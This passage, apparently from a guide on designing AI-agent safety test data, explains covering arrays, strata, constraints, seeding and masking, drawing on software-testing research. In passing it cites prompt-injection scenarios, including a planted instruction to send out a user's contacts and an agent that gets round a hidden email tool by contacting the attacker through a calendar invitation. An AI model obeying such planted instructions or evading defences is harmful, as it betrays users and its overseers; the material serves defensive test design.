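A stratum protects a rare cell only if it is narrow enough to separate that cell from more common ones. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 scenarios for the example grid of 2,000 cells and divides them equally among the strata. Suppose also that one cell is a tenth as likely to come up as the average cell in its stratum, wherever the developer draws the boundaries.

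| Strata | Number of strata | Cells in each | Scenarios for each, on average | Chance that the rare cell appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Harm type | 10 | 200 | 100 | 5% |
| Harm type and risk source | 80 | 25 | 12.5 | 5% |
| Harm type, risk source and severity | 400 | 5 | 2.5 | 5% |
| Every cell | 2,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

Narrowing the strata makes no difference here until the cell has its own stratum. At that point there are 2,000 strata, and 1,000 scenarios can fill at most half of them.

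Broad strata do work when a combination is rare because one of its levels is rare. If only 1% of a generator's output has severity 5, 1,000 scenarios include about ten at that level, and any particular severity 5 cell has a 2.5% chance of appearing (assuming all severity 5 cells are equally likely). Setting aside 200 scenarios for severity 5 raises the chance to 39%. A developer should therefore look first for levels that the generator rarely produces, and use narrow strata for combinations that remain rare even when each of their levels is common.

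The developer could also use strata of different widths, giving every cell of severity 4 or 5 its own stratum and grouping the milder cells by harm type and risk source. Without the 80 contradictory cells that combine severity 5 with reversibility 1, this makes 720 narrow strata and 80 broad ones. One scenario per stratum uses 800 of the 1,000, which leaves 200 for the strata where a second example would be most useful. But if the developer adds the 14 failure modes of the original taxonomy as a fifth axis, the 720 narrow strata become 10,080, too many for 1,000 scenarios to cover.

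## Covering arrays in software testing

A developer who can't write a scenario for every cell can still include every small combination of levels. Software testers do this with a *covering array*, a list of test cases in which every combination of *t* levels from different axes appears at least once. The number *t* is the array's *strength*, and testers call strength 2 *pairwise*. The method saves work because each test case contains many combinations. A scenario on the example grid includes six pairs of levels and four triples.

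Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give a small array for three on-off switches. It works equally well for three abilities of an agent:

| Scenario | Reads private mail | Opens untrusted web pages | Sends messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
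| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, so four scenarios cover all 12 pairs, while full crossing would take eight. But no row has three yeses, so the array leaves out the most dangerous agent, which has all three abilities required for the theft of private mail described earlier. An array of strength 3 would include this agent, but with only three axes it would need all eight rows.

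Whether pairwise coverage is enough depends on the *interaction order* of the failures, which is the number of axes whose levels must coincide for a failure to appear. The mail theft, for example, has order 3.

### An 80-row array for the example grid

To build a pairwise array for the example grid, number the harm types i = 0 to 9 and the risk sources j = 0 to 7, in the order of the original table. Number severity and reversibility from 0 to 4, so that 0 stands for level 1. Then write one row for each combination of i and j, and set

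severity = (i + j) mod 5

reversibility = (i + 2j) mod 5

where "mod 5" means the remainder after dividing by 5. Financial harm is i = 1 and corrupted tool feedback is j = 6, so severity is 7 mod 5 = 2 and reversibility is 13 mod 5 = 3. The developer would request a scenario about financial harm from corrupted tool feedback with severity level 3 and reversibility level 4.

The 80 rows contain all 285 pairs:

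- **Harm type and risk source (80 pairs).** Each has its own row.
- **Harm type with severity or reversibility (100 pairs).** Keep i fixed and let j run from 0 to 4. Then i + j takes all five remainders, and so does i + 2j, because 2j runs through 0, 2, 4, 1 and 3.
- **Risk source with severity or reversibility (80 pairs).** Keep j fixed and let i run from 0 to 4. Both formulas again take all five remainders.
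- **Severity and reversibility (25 pairs).** For any severity s and reversibility r, choose j = r − s and i = 2s − r, both mod 5. Then i + j = s and i + 2j = r.

No shorter list can do this, because there are 80 pairs of harm type and risk source, and each row contains only one. An array of strength t needs at least as many rows as the product of the lengths of its t longest axes. For the example grid at strength 3, that minimum is 10 × 8 × 5 = 400. An array with exactly 400 rows can be built by giving each combination of harm type, risk source and severity s one row, with reversibility set to (i + j + s) mod 5. At strength 4, the array must include the full grid.

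The 80 rows contain only 250 of the 1,250 triples (20%) and 80 of the 2,000 cells (4%). The payroll scenario from the beginning, with severity 4 and reversibility 2, isn't one of the 80 rows, although all six of its pairs appear in them.

The formulas also tie the axes together, since harm type and severity jointly fix the reversibility. Physical harm with severity 5 appears in two rows, and both have reversibility 1. If severity 5 means permanent harm, both rows are contradictory, and the array has no usable scenario for catastrophic physical harm. (Software testers' tools can take forbidden pairs into account while they build the array.)

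### How the number of rows grows

For n axes with v levels each, the number of rows in a covering array of strength t is roughly proportional to vᵗ log n.

Draw N rows at random. A row contains a given combination of t levels with probability 1/vᵗ, so all N rows miss it with probability (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ, or about e^(−N/vᵗ). If C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t axes from n, there are C(n, t) × vᵗ combinations to cover, and the expected number of missing ones is about

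C(n, t) × vᵗ × e^(−N/vᵗ)

Once this average falls below 1, at least one possible list of N rows must miss nothing, because the average could not be below 1 if every list missed something. That happens when

N > vᵗ × ln(C(n, t) × vᵗ)

The number of axes appears only inside the logarithm, whereas the number of levels is raised to the power t. For ten axes with five levels each, the argument guarantees a pairwise array of about 176 rows. Good algorithms do much better:

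| Grid | All combinations | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 axes, 5 levels each | 9,765,625 | 49 | 307 | 1,865 |
| 10 axes, 10 levels each | 10 billion | 172 | 2,367 | 29,231 |
| 20 axes, 10 levels each | 10²⁰ | 215 | 3,463 | 48,374 |
| Example grid (10, 8, 5 and 5 levels) | 2,000 | 80 | 400 | 2,000 |

The counts for ten-level axes come from *Practical Combinatorial Testing*. Doubling the levels per axis from five to ten more than triples the size of the pairwise array, but doubling the axes from ten to twenty increases it by only a quarter. NIST therefore advises testers to keep each parameter below about ten values, and it reports test sets for more than 2,000 parameters.

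Most software suits this advice because it has many settings with few values each. A program with 34 on-off settings has 17 billion configurations, but 33 tests cover every combination of values for any three settings. A risk grid has few axes, some with many values. The example grid has four axes, two of them long, so a pairwise array reduces it by a factor of 25 and a strength-3 array by a factor of only five. Adding the 14 failure modes as a fifth axis would raise the minimum to 140 rows at strength 2 and 1,120 at strength 3.

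Short axes add far fewer rows. Two more five-level axes, set to (i + 3j) mod 5 and (i + 4j) mod 5, would fit into the same 80 rows with every pair still covered, although the grid would grow to 50,000 cells. An eleventh harm type would add at least eight rows. Covering arrays are therefore most useful when developers describe scenarios with many questions that have few possible answers, such as whether a backup exists or whether a person reviews the action, and use as few long lists of categories as possible.

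Adding axes makes each row harder to turn into a believable story. A row with ten axes contains 45 pairs. If 2% of pairs are incoherent and the rows mix levels at random, about 40% of rows contain none, compared with 89% on a four-axis grid.

### What fault records show about interaction order

Covering all pairs or triples is a good strategy only if few failures need a larger combination of levels. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed 329 error reports from the development of a NASA system that collects and stores scientific data. They counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure, a number called the failure's order. If a microwave oven fails when its power is on "High" and its timer is at 20 minutes, the order is 2.

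They compared the results with earlier studies of medical device recalls, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* adds network security products and a module of TCAS, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The TCAS errors were planted by researchers, and all the others occurred naturally. The table gives the percentage of failures with at most the stated order:

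| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Mozilla browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Apache server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| TCAS (planted errors) | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

A pairwise array that included the right levels would have triggered between 62% and 97% of the natural failures, and a strength-4 array would have triggered at least 96%. A separate set of 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker make a system unavailable, involved even fewer conditions, with 93% depending on one and none on more than three.

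NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule and recommends covering all combinations of four to six values where failures would be costly. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes such testing as "effectively exhaustive" but notes that it doesn't guarantee finding every defect. NIST's *Combinatorial testing* page, updated in 2025, reports that researchers still haven't found a failure involving more than six factors.

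That record is less reassuring than it seems, because failures that need many conditions are also the least likely to occur and be reported. If a failure needs eight independent conditions, each of which holds in one run out of ten, it will appear about once in 100 million runs. A failure that needs only two such conditions will appear about once in 100 runs. A database of reported faults would therefore contain many failures of order 2 and perhaps none of order 8, even if the program had equal numbers of both.

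Incomplete reports may add to this bias. The medical study covered 342 recalls, but only 109 had enough detail to count the conditions. If engineers find complicated failures harder to explain, such failures may well be more common among the other 233. The browser and server reports were biased the other way, because the researchers counted a condition when it was unclear whether it was necessary. Some failures listed at order 6 may therefore be simpler. Kuhn calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive" in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*.

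The percentages also count every failure equally, regardless of the harm it did. Three of the 109 medical recalls had an order above 2, and the table would look the same whether those three were trivial or fatal. But serious failures can have simple causes. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo point out that the Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity exceeded that of the earlier Ariane 4, a single condition. A zero in one database field disabled the warship USS Yorktown. A rare cell may be dangerous because of only one or two of its levels, in which case even a pairwise array would cover them.

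A more serious gap is that an ordinary covering array specifies which levels occur in a test but not their order, so it can miss failures that depend on sequence. The Mars Pathfinder spacecraft deadlocked after a complex series of events. Many agent failures also depend on sequence. In ATBench's two-episode trajectories, for example, the danger may lie in a permission granted earlier. A developer could add an axis with "permission granted earlier" as a level, but only after identifying that risk.

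### The dispute over pairwise testing

Pairwise testing became popular enough to draw criticism. Bach and Schroeder (2006) gave *Pairwise Testing* the subtitle "a best practice that isn't". Bach, a software testing consultant, says combinatorial testing is one of his favourite things, but that the hype about pairwise testing is unhelpful and needs debunking.

A covering array covers only the levels on the developer's list, so if the list omits instructions from another agent, no scenario will include them, whatever the array's strength. Arrays also don't account for how often combinations occur. If nine out of ten users keep the default settings, a pairwise array may test those settings together once or not at all. Someone still has to judge every result, and *Practical Combinatorial Testing* concedes that 1,000 test inputs are of little help if nobody knows what the program should do with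 them. Judging results is often the hardest part of testing agents, since people can disagree about whether a reply was safe.

Planning an array can also take time away from looking at the product. A tester writing for DevelopSense, who describes Bach and Schroeder's paper as an "earthquake", regrets planning tests when the product urgently needed someone to operate and observe it. A developer of agent data could make the same mistake by refining a grid for weeks before reading any transcripts.

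Researchers disagree about whether covering arrays find more faults than random tests. Schroeder, Bolaki and Gopu (2004), in *Comparing the fault detection effectiveness of n-way and random test suites*, planted faults in software and found no significant difference between covering arrays and random test sets in detecting them. The random sets contained nearly as many combinations as the arrays, so there was little room for a difference.

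Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial and Random Testing Effectiveness for a Grid Computer Simulator*, attribute this to the software that Schroeder and colleagues chose. In one of their two programs, 16 of 18 variables had only two values, and in the other, 18 of 19 had two or three. Random tests cover nearly all combinations of such variables. In simulations with 10 to 25 two-valued variables, random sets of the same size as a covering array contained 94% to 99% of the combinations on average, but with ten variables of ten values each, they contained only 82% of the pairs.

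Kuhn and colleagues also ran their own experiment on a program that simulates a network of computers. It has 14 settings, and some configurations lead to deadlock, in which parts of the network wait for each other indefinitely. They built arrays of strengths 2, 3 and 4, compared each with eight random sets of the same size, and repeated this for five lengths of simulation. The ranges below span the five lengths:

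| Strength | Tests | Deadlocks found by the array | Average found by random sets | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 0 | 0.25–0.75 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 161 | 2–3 | 3 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 752 | 14 | 10.1–13.3 | 0.02 |

Random testing did better than the pairwise array, and the array of strength 4 did better than random testing. Both differences are less certain than the p-values suggest, because the p-values were calculated as if the five lengths were separate comparisons, although each array's tests were the same at every length. Deadlocks occurred in roughly 2% of simulations, so any 28 tests have about a 57% chance of finding none. Random sets of 752 tests found 11.7 deadlocks on average. If deadlocks are independent from test to test, that number would typically vary by three or four between sets, so a result of 14 would not be unusual.

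Other comparisons also disagree. Kuhn and colleagues list four studies in which covering arrays found more faults, and one in which they only slightly increased how much of the code the tests executed.

### Arrays and random sets on the example grid

How much a covering array improves on random tests depends on the number of axes and levels. An array of strength t with v levels per axis has at least vᵗ rows, and a random set of that size contains any given combination of t levels with a probability of at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Arrays for many axes need more rows than this minimum, and a random set of the same length then contains a larger share of the combinations. For ten axes with five levels each, a random set as long as the array contains on average 86% of the pairs at strength 2 and 95% of the four-way combinations at strength 4.

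The 80-row array for the example grid is as short as possible, so random sampling compares badly with it. Eighty random cells contain, on average:

| | 80-row array | 80 random cells |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of harm type and risk source (of 80) | 80 | 51 |
| All pairs (of 285) | 285 | 224 |
| All triples (of 1,250) | 250 | 280 |

A developer who drew cells at random would need about 400 on average to cover every pair of harm type and risk source, five times as many as the array needs. Compared with software that has many settings, a risk grid thus benefits less from using a covering array instead of full crossing, but more from using one instead of random sampling.

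The last line of the table shows a drawback of the array's regularity. Harm type and severity fix the reversibility, so the array repeats some triples and misses others that random cells would have included. Kuhn and colleagues similarly suggest that their pairwise array did poorly because a compact array may contain fewer of the larger combinations than random tests do. They conclude that the smallest array isn't necessarily the best for testing. On the example grid, a developer could keep the 80 rows to guarantee that every pair is covered and add random cells for variety.

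The guarantee is most valuable when several combinations are dangerous. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* notes that a random set covering a share c of the combinations has only a cᵐ chance of triggering all of m independent failures. With 79% of pairs covered and ten dangerous pairs, that chance is about 9%. The argument is simpler for training data, because the developer wants examples of every pair whether or not current agents fail on it.

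### Do learned models fail in the same way?

These fault records all come from programs that people wrote, and one explanation for their low interaction orders doesn't apply to neural networks. A program fails when its inputs cause faulty code to run, and the conditions that determine which code runs usually involve few variables. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* reports that of 7,685 such conditions in aircraft software, 74% depended on a single variable and 99% on four or fewer. A neural network has no comparable conditions, and almost any part of its input can influence the output, so the claim that its failures also have low interaction orders needs separate evidence.

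The oldest relevant case is the Remote Agent, an AI system that planned the operations of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention and didn't use machine learning. In a study cited by Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, testing all pairs of input values found more than 80% of the bugs that made the planner produce wrong plans or no plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. The study didn't cover combinations of three or more values.

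The most direct evidence on learned models comes from classifiers. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) measure how often a model still classifies inputs correctly after they are distorted, for example by blurring, brightening or enlarging an image. Three kinds of distortion, each at a level from 0 (none) to 5, give 216 combinations: one without distortion, 15 with a single distortion, 75 with two and 125 with all three. They tested the model with one and two distortions, then trained a second model on the results to predict the effect of three or four.

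On five tasks, four with images and one with text, the predictions of overall accuracy under three and four distortions were off by less than 7%. Using predictions also cut the number of classifier runs by 60–80%. This suggests that combinations of three or four distortions mostly follow patterns already visible in pairs, which is encouraging for pairwise methods.

But the result is about averages. If 124 of the 125 triple distortions were predicted perfectly and the remaining one had a true accuracy of 10% instead of the predicted 95%, the average would be off by only 0.7 percentage points. That combination could be the rare dangerous one a safety developer is looking for.

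The experiment also shows why interaction order is a less precise idea for learned models than for ordinary software, where a combination either triggers a fault or doesn't. In an example from Arif and colleagues, a model keeps 90%, 80% and 70% of its accuracy under three separate distortions. If the distortions act independently, it keeps only about 50% when all three occur together (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). Several small weaknesses then add up to a large one without any statistical interaction.

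Random variation in a model's behaviour also weakens the guarantee of a covering array. If a pair of levels makes an agent fail in 30% of runs, a single test will usually miss the failure, and a developer needs nine runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Running each row of the 80-row array nine times takes 720 runs.

Most research on coverage for neural networks measures how much of a network's internal activity the tests trigger, rather than which combinations they cover. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers and lists the relation between this structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. So it isn't safe to assume that more coverage of any kind finds more failures in a model.

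No published study appears to have measured interaction order for agent safety. Experiments that change one property of a scenario come close, but they don't show which other properties a failure requires. For example, when Shang and colleagues removed the chance to review an action, many safe responses became unsafe. Those failures may have an order above 1, because the scenarios already contained a tempting task, a dangerous tool and something to lose, and any of these may also have been necessary.

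Even the number of conditions needed for a failure can depend on how the failure is described. In Owiredu-Ashley's tests, an agent whose email tool was hidden followed a planted instruction by sending the attacker a calendar invitation. Hiding the email tool is a necessary condition if the failure is "the agent gets around the defence", but not if it is "the agent contacts the attacker", because the agent could otherwise have sent an email. The interaction order is therefore one higher under the first description.

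A developer could measure interaction order on the example grid by starting from cells where an agent fails and changing one axis at a time. Each cell has 9 + 7 + 4 + 4 = 24 neighbours that differ on a single axis, so testing each neighbour ten times would take 240 runs per failure. If the agent fails just as often at every level of severity and reversibility, but only with one harm type and one risk source, the failure has order 2. The hard part would be rewriting a scenario so that only one level changes. The failure may also depend on something outside the grid, such as trajectory length.

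Until someone does this, strength 2 rests on an untested assumption about agents, and the theft of private mail is a known counterexample. A developer whose grid has only four axes may not need the assumption, because strength 3 takes 400 scenarios, which is feasible for a project that can handle 1,000.

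## Covering arrays with forbidden and compulsory combinations

The 80-row array for the example grid contains every pair of levels, including pairs that make no sense. Suppose the developer applies the earlier rule forbidding reversibility 1 ("no lasting change") with severities 2 to 5. Sixteen rows have reversibility 1, and four of those have severity 1, so the other 12 break the rule. Each of these 12 also contains five permitted pairs, many of which appear in no other row, so deleting the 12 from the finished list would leave those pairs uncovered.

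| Axes | Permitted pairs | Permitted pairs lost with the 12 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Harm type and risk source | 80 | 12 |
| Harm type and severity | 50 | 8 |
| Harm type and reversibility | 50 | 8 |
| Risk source and severity | 40 | 6 |
| Risk source and reversibility | 40 | 6 |
| Severity and reversibility | 21 | 0 |
| **Total** | **281** | **40** |

The remaining 68 rows cover only 241 of the 281 permitted pairs. One of the missing pairs is physical harm with severity 5. The rule meant to remove contradictions deleted both rows that contained this pair because they had reversibility 1, so the data now includes no catastrophic injuries.

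Software testers also run into impossible combinations. Czerwonka's *Pairwise Testing in Real World* gives the example of a test that formats a disk of more than 4 gigabytes with the old FAT file system. The test can't run, but it may be the only one that combines FAT with a particular type of disk array, so removing it could leave that pair untested.

### Repairing the array by hand

Each bad row has to give up either its severity or its reversibility. Four of them combine physical harm or fairness harm with direct prompt injection or corrupted tool feedback, and all four have severity 5 and reversibility 1. The developer can change them as follows:

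| | Direct prompt injection | Corrupted tool feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Physical harm** | severity 5, reversibility 5 | severity 1, reversibility 1 |
| **Fairness harm** | severity 1, reversibility 1 | severity 5, reversibility 5 |

Each harm type and each risk source now appears once with severity 5 and once with reversibility 1, and no row breaks the rule. The same exchange fixes the four bad rows that combine financial or societal harm with indirect prompt injection or the agent's own failure.

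The last four bad rows are harder to fix because each belongs to a different harm type. One row can't restore both the missing severity and the missing reversibility, so the developer also has to change four sound rows. For example, psychological harm appears twice with severity 5 and reversibility 5, once with a malicious user and once with a malicious tool. The developer can change the first to severity 1 and reversibility 1 without losing any pair. The whole repair changes 16 rows and adds none, so 80 rows cover all 281 permitted pairs.

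### How PICT and ACTS build arrays around rules

Repairs like this become impractical when there are many rules, so testers use tools that apply the rules while building the array. One is PICT, which Microsoft has used since 2000. The tester lists the axes and their levels and adds rules such as "if reversibility is 1, then severity is 1", which replaces four forbidden pairs.

As Czerwonka explains, PICT first makes a table for every two axes, with a slot for each pair of levels, and marks the forbidden pairs as excluded. Then it builds one row at a time. It starts each row with an uncovered pair from the table with the most uncovered pairs, then adds the levels that cover the most new pairs without creating an excluded combination. It stops when every permitted pair is covered.

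PICT can also apply rules about three levels at once, such as the earlier rule against financial harm with severity 5 and reversibility 1. A table of pairs can't represent such a combination, so PICT adds a table for the three axes and excludes the combination there. Each pair within the combination can still appear in other rows.

ACTS, a free tool from NIST, uses an algorithm called IPOG that works through the axes in order. For a pairwise array, it combines all the levels of the first two axes, then extends each row with a level of the third. If some pairs are still missing, it adds rows for them before moving to the next axis. If the developer has set rules, ACTS checks each level against them before accepting it.

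### Implied constraints

Rules can combine to create an *implied constraint*, a ban that nobody decided on. Suppose a bank promises to reverse every mistaken payment, so the developer forbids financial harm with reversibility 2 to 5. The first rule already allows reversibility 1 only with severity 1. Together the two rules forbid financial harm above severity 1, which leaves eight of its 200 cells.

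A tool has to work out such constraints before it starts, or it will keep searching for a row that can't exist. In one of Czerwonka's examples, level 0 on axis A forces a level on B, which forces a level on C, which forces level 1 on A. Level 0 on A is therefore impossible, and PICT has to exclude five pairs instead of the three the tester listed.

Implied constraints can also remove dangerous cells by accident. Each of the two rules about financial harm looks reasonable alone, and a reviewer who checked them separately might not notice that the data no longer contains any scenario with a lost pension. A developer should therefore have the tool list every pair that the rules exclude, including those excluded only by implication, and review that list.

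### When rules make an array longer or shorter

*Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, July 2026) studies the smallest possible pairwise arrays when every axis is an on-off setting and the rules forbid some pairs.

Without forbidden pairs, the answer has been known since the early 1970s. The minimum for k settings is the smallest N for which

k ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

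where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Three settings need four tests, four need five, and any number from five to ten needs six. When N is even, there is a simple recipe. Each setting is on in half the tests and off in the other half, and no two settings have identical or exactly opposite columns.

Forbidden pairs upset this balance. If setting A can be on only when B is on, B must be on in more tests than A, because the array also needs a test with B on and A off. The two columns can't both be half on and half off, which can make the array longer. But each forbidden pair also leaves one fewer pair to cover, which can make the array shorter. In one example with five settings, the smallest array has six tests with zero or one forbidden pair, five with two, and six with three.

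One of the paper's small cases fits an agent with three safeguards: logging, confirmation prompts and human review. If company policy allows at most one of them to be off, three tests, each with a different safeguard off, cover every permitted pair of settings. Three unrestricted settings would need four tests. Adding a fourth setting, such as whether the agent may open web pages, doubles the minimum to six, because each safeguard has to be off once with web access and once without, and no two safeguards can be off in the same test. Four unrestricted settings would need five.

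Serra and colleagues also generated 300 random problems with 10 to 50 settings and 1 to 80 forbidden pairs. Among the problems their exact method solved, one to ten forbidden pairs generally increased the minimum number of tests, while 20 or more sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it. Finding the minimum is computationally hard, and the exact method often ran out of time. A faster approximate method solved more than twice as many problems and matched every minimum the exact method had found.

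The rules made a valid array impossible in 76 of the 300 problems, including all those with 80 forbidden pairs, but ACTS still returned arrays for these problems. Developers should therefore check the finished rows against the rules, whichever tool produced them.

These results apply directly only to on-off settings. In the example grid, the two longest axes, harm type and risk source, set the minimum at 80 rows. A rule can lower that minimum only if it forbids some pair of harm type and risk source.

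### One absurd element can hide the rest of a scenario

Even a complete array can test less than it appears to. *Masking* occurs when one element of a test stops the others from having any effect. Czerwonka's example is a function that adds the square roots of two numbers. The function checks each number in turn and stops with an error if it finds a negative one. A test with two negative numbers never reaches the second check, so it would not reveal that the second check was missing.

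Fögen and Lichter (2018) point out in *Combinatorial Testing with Constraints for Negative Test Cases* that most methods deal explicitly with single invalid values but only indirectly with invalid combinations. Yilmaz describes a related problem in software with many configurations. Individual tests often have their own requirements, and a test that can't run in a configuration skips every combination that configuration was supposed to cover.

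Agent scenarios can fail in the same way when someone writes them. Suppose a developer adds workplace as a fifth axis, with "space station" as one of its levels. A reviewer finds a space station silly and rejects the scenario. The dataset loses all ten pairs in that row, including six that had nothing to do with the workplace.

Suppose the developer attempts each row of the original 80-row array once, and the checks accept a random 52% of drafts, the acceptance rate reported for AgentDoG. On average, the finished data will contain about 192 of the 285 pairs, or 67%. Real rejections probably cluster around the strangest and most disturbing elements, so the missing pairs are more likely to be the ones a safety developer needs.

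Masking can also happen when an agent runs a finished scenario. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out where a former partner lives, and the first relevant web page contains a hidden instruction to send out the user's contacts. A well-trained agent refuses immediately and never opens the page. The result counts as safe, but it doesn't show whether the agent would obey the hidden instruction.

According to the manual in Nantes Université's *Pairwise Independent Combinatorial Testing tool*, testers can mark a level as invalid so that PICT combines it only with valid levels. They can also add a dummy level, "NA", for axes that stop mattering once an error occurs, so that the array doesn't count pairs it never tests. The manual warns that the rules for dummy levels become more complicated with each new source of errors.

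Agent developers can't apply the first remedy everywhere, because some failures need several dangerous elements at once. Czerwonka recommends testing invalid values together only if each is also tested separately. A developer could write one scenario with a malicious request, another with a hidden instruction and a third with both. The developer should then count coverage only from scenarios that passed the checks and in which the agent encountered the risk.

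### Does coverage of permitted combinations predict faults?

That count is useful only if higher coverage is associated with finding more faults. Qin, Cui and colleagues tested this in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (October 2026), using eight programs with 912 known faults. Five were command-line tools with planted faults. The other three, BusyBox, Drupal and the Linux kernel, had real faults that their developers had confirmed and fixed.

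For each program, the team used the first 40%, 60%, 80% or all of its settings, which gave 32 scenarios. They generated more than 270,000 sets of 2 to 50 tests that obeyed the program's rules, some at random and some by choosing each new test to be as different as possible from the earlier ones. They compared the number of faults each set found against three kinds of measures: how many permitted combinations the tests cover, how evenly the tests are spread out, and how many deliberately altered rules the tests violate.

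Qin and colleagues conclude that the best predictor is the share of permitted combinations that a set covers, especially combinations of three levels. On average, this share accounted for 59% of the variation in faults found. They explain that coverage of pairs soon reaches 100% and then no longer distinguishes between sets, while larger combinations multiply so fast that the measure becomes insensitive. The measure based on altered rules accounted for 50% of the variation in random sets and 44% in spread-out ones.

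Coverage's lead over the other measures is less clear than the conclusion suggests. A weighted average of coverage at several strengths accounted for slightly more of the variation, about 60%. It did worse on a second statistic, but the published table for that statistic repeats the weighted average's values from the first, apparently by mistake. The best measure of even spread took too long to compute in 12 scenarios. In the other 20, it did nearly as well as coverage for random sets (53% against 56%) and slightly better for spread-out ones (57% against 56%).

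The strength of the relationship also varied by scenario, from 4% to 95% for random sets, excluding a scenario with only six possible test sets. Some of the relationship probably reflects the size of the sets, since a set of 50 tests covers more combinations and finds more faults than a set of two. None of the sets was built as a covering array, and the study counted all faults equally, however serious. The study gives agent developers a reason to report coverage of triples as well as pairs, but it is not evidence that high coverage includes the worst cases.

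### Seeding: making dangerous rows compulsory

A developer who already knows that a combination is dangerous should make it compulsory through *seeding* rather than rely on the tool to include it. The developer supplies the required rows, and the tool puts them into the array, counts their pairs as covered and generates other rows to cover the remaining pairs.

The infusion pump scenario, which combines direct prompt injection, physical harm, severity 5 and reversibility 5, is a good candidate for a seed. A seed can also be partial. For example, the developer could specify the first three levels and let the tool choose the reversibility. On the example grid, a single seed doesn't have to lengthen the array, because it can replace the row that would have combined the same harm type and risk source. A second seed with that harm type and risk source raises the minimum length to 81 rows.

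Seeding also helps with masking. After the quality checks, the developer can feed the accepted scenarios back as seeds, and the tool adds rows only for the pairs that are still missing.

According to its manual, however, PICT completely skips any seed that breaks a rule. The manual mentions warnings for seeds with unknown axes or levels, but not for seeds that break rules. If a reviewer has wrongly forbidden combining direct prompt injection with physical harm, the infusion pump row could disappear from the array without anyone noticing. A developer should check that every seed is in the output and treat a missing one as evidence against the rule it breaks.

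Weights can't replace seeds. A tester can give some levels more weight in PICT, but PICT uses the weights only when the choice doesn't affect coverage. Giving severity 5 a weight of 10 doesn't make it appear ten times as often.

### Variable strength: covering some axes more thoroughly

If a developer knows which axes are dangerous together but not which levels, *variable strength* is more suitable. The array covers every combination of three or four levels within a chosen group of axes, but only every pair elsewhere.

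Suppose the developer chooses harm type, severity and reversibility for coverage at strength 3. There are 10 harm types and 21 permitted pairs of severity and reversibility, so the array needs at least 210 rows. Those rows are enough if the developer rotates the eight risk sources through the 21 rows of each harm type, starting one source later for each new harm type. Every risk source then appears with every harm type and with every permitted pair of severity and reversibility. Strength 3 on all four axes would need at least 400 rows.

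With on-off settings, the additional protection can require no extra tests. Suppose an agent has 20 such settings, including the three abilities required for the theft of private mail. Pairwise coverage of 20 settings takes eight tests. The developer can start with the eight possible combinations of the three abilities, so that each ability is on in half of the tests, and then fill in the columns for the other 17 settings using the recipe for even N. The eight tests then cover all pairs and include the agent with all three abilities. Covering every triple of the 20 settings would take at least 16 tests.

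### Who names the dangerous combinations

Neither device helps find new dangers, because someone has to name the rows or axes in advance. The developer who runs the tool is often the wrong person to do this alone. A nurse or hospital engineer is more likely to think of the infusion pump, and a security specialist is more likely to think of the mail theft.

Missing a dangerous combination is worse than seeding a harmless one, which adds at most one unnecessary scenario. The 210-row array contains at most 210 of the 400 combinations of harm type, risk source and severity. If the danger is a particular source causing a particular severe harm, the developer has strengthened the wrong group of axes, and the array may omit that combination.

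Seeding has the same weakness. Suppose the example grid contains ten catastrophic cells, and the experts name six. With six seeds in an 80-row array, 74 rows remain for the nearly 1,700 other permitted cells. If those rows are equally likely to fall on any of these cells, each of the four unnamed catastrophic cells has about a 4% chance of appearing, and the array has only about a one-in-six chance of including at least one of them. Adding 200 different random rows would raise the chance for each unnamed cell to about 16%.

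## Driving tests: directing samples towards failures

Testers of automated vehicles also have to look for dangerous combinations that no expert has named. A driving scenario combines a road layout, weather, other traffic and the behaviour of every driver, so the number of combinations multiplies as it does in a risk grid. Many are physically impossible, such as two cars starting in the same spot or a car taking a bend faster than its tyres can grip.

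Crashes are rare among the possible combinations. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 2,000 random simulations of a commercial self-driving truck. This took 26 hours and produced no collisions, but the collision rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. Estimating the probability of a rare event takes even longer than finding one. According to *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019), estimating a probability of 1 in 1,000 with a relative error of 1% takes 10 million random samples. Testers have therefore developed ways to aim their samples at likely failures.

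### Fixed categories and sampled numbers

Some properties of a driving scenario are categories, such as the type of road, and others are numbers, such as speed. A covering array needs a short list of levels for each axis, so experts usually pick a few representative speeds. In *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues argue that a speed that is representative on a straight road may not be representative on a sharp bend.

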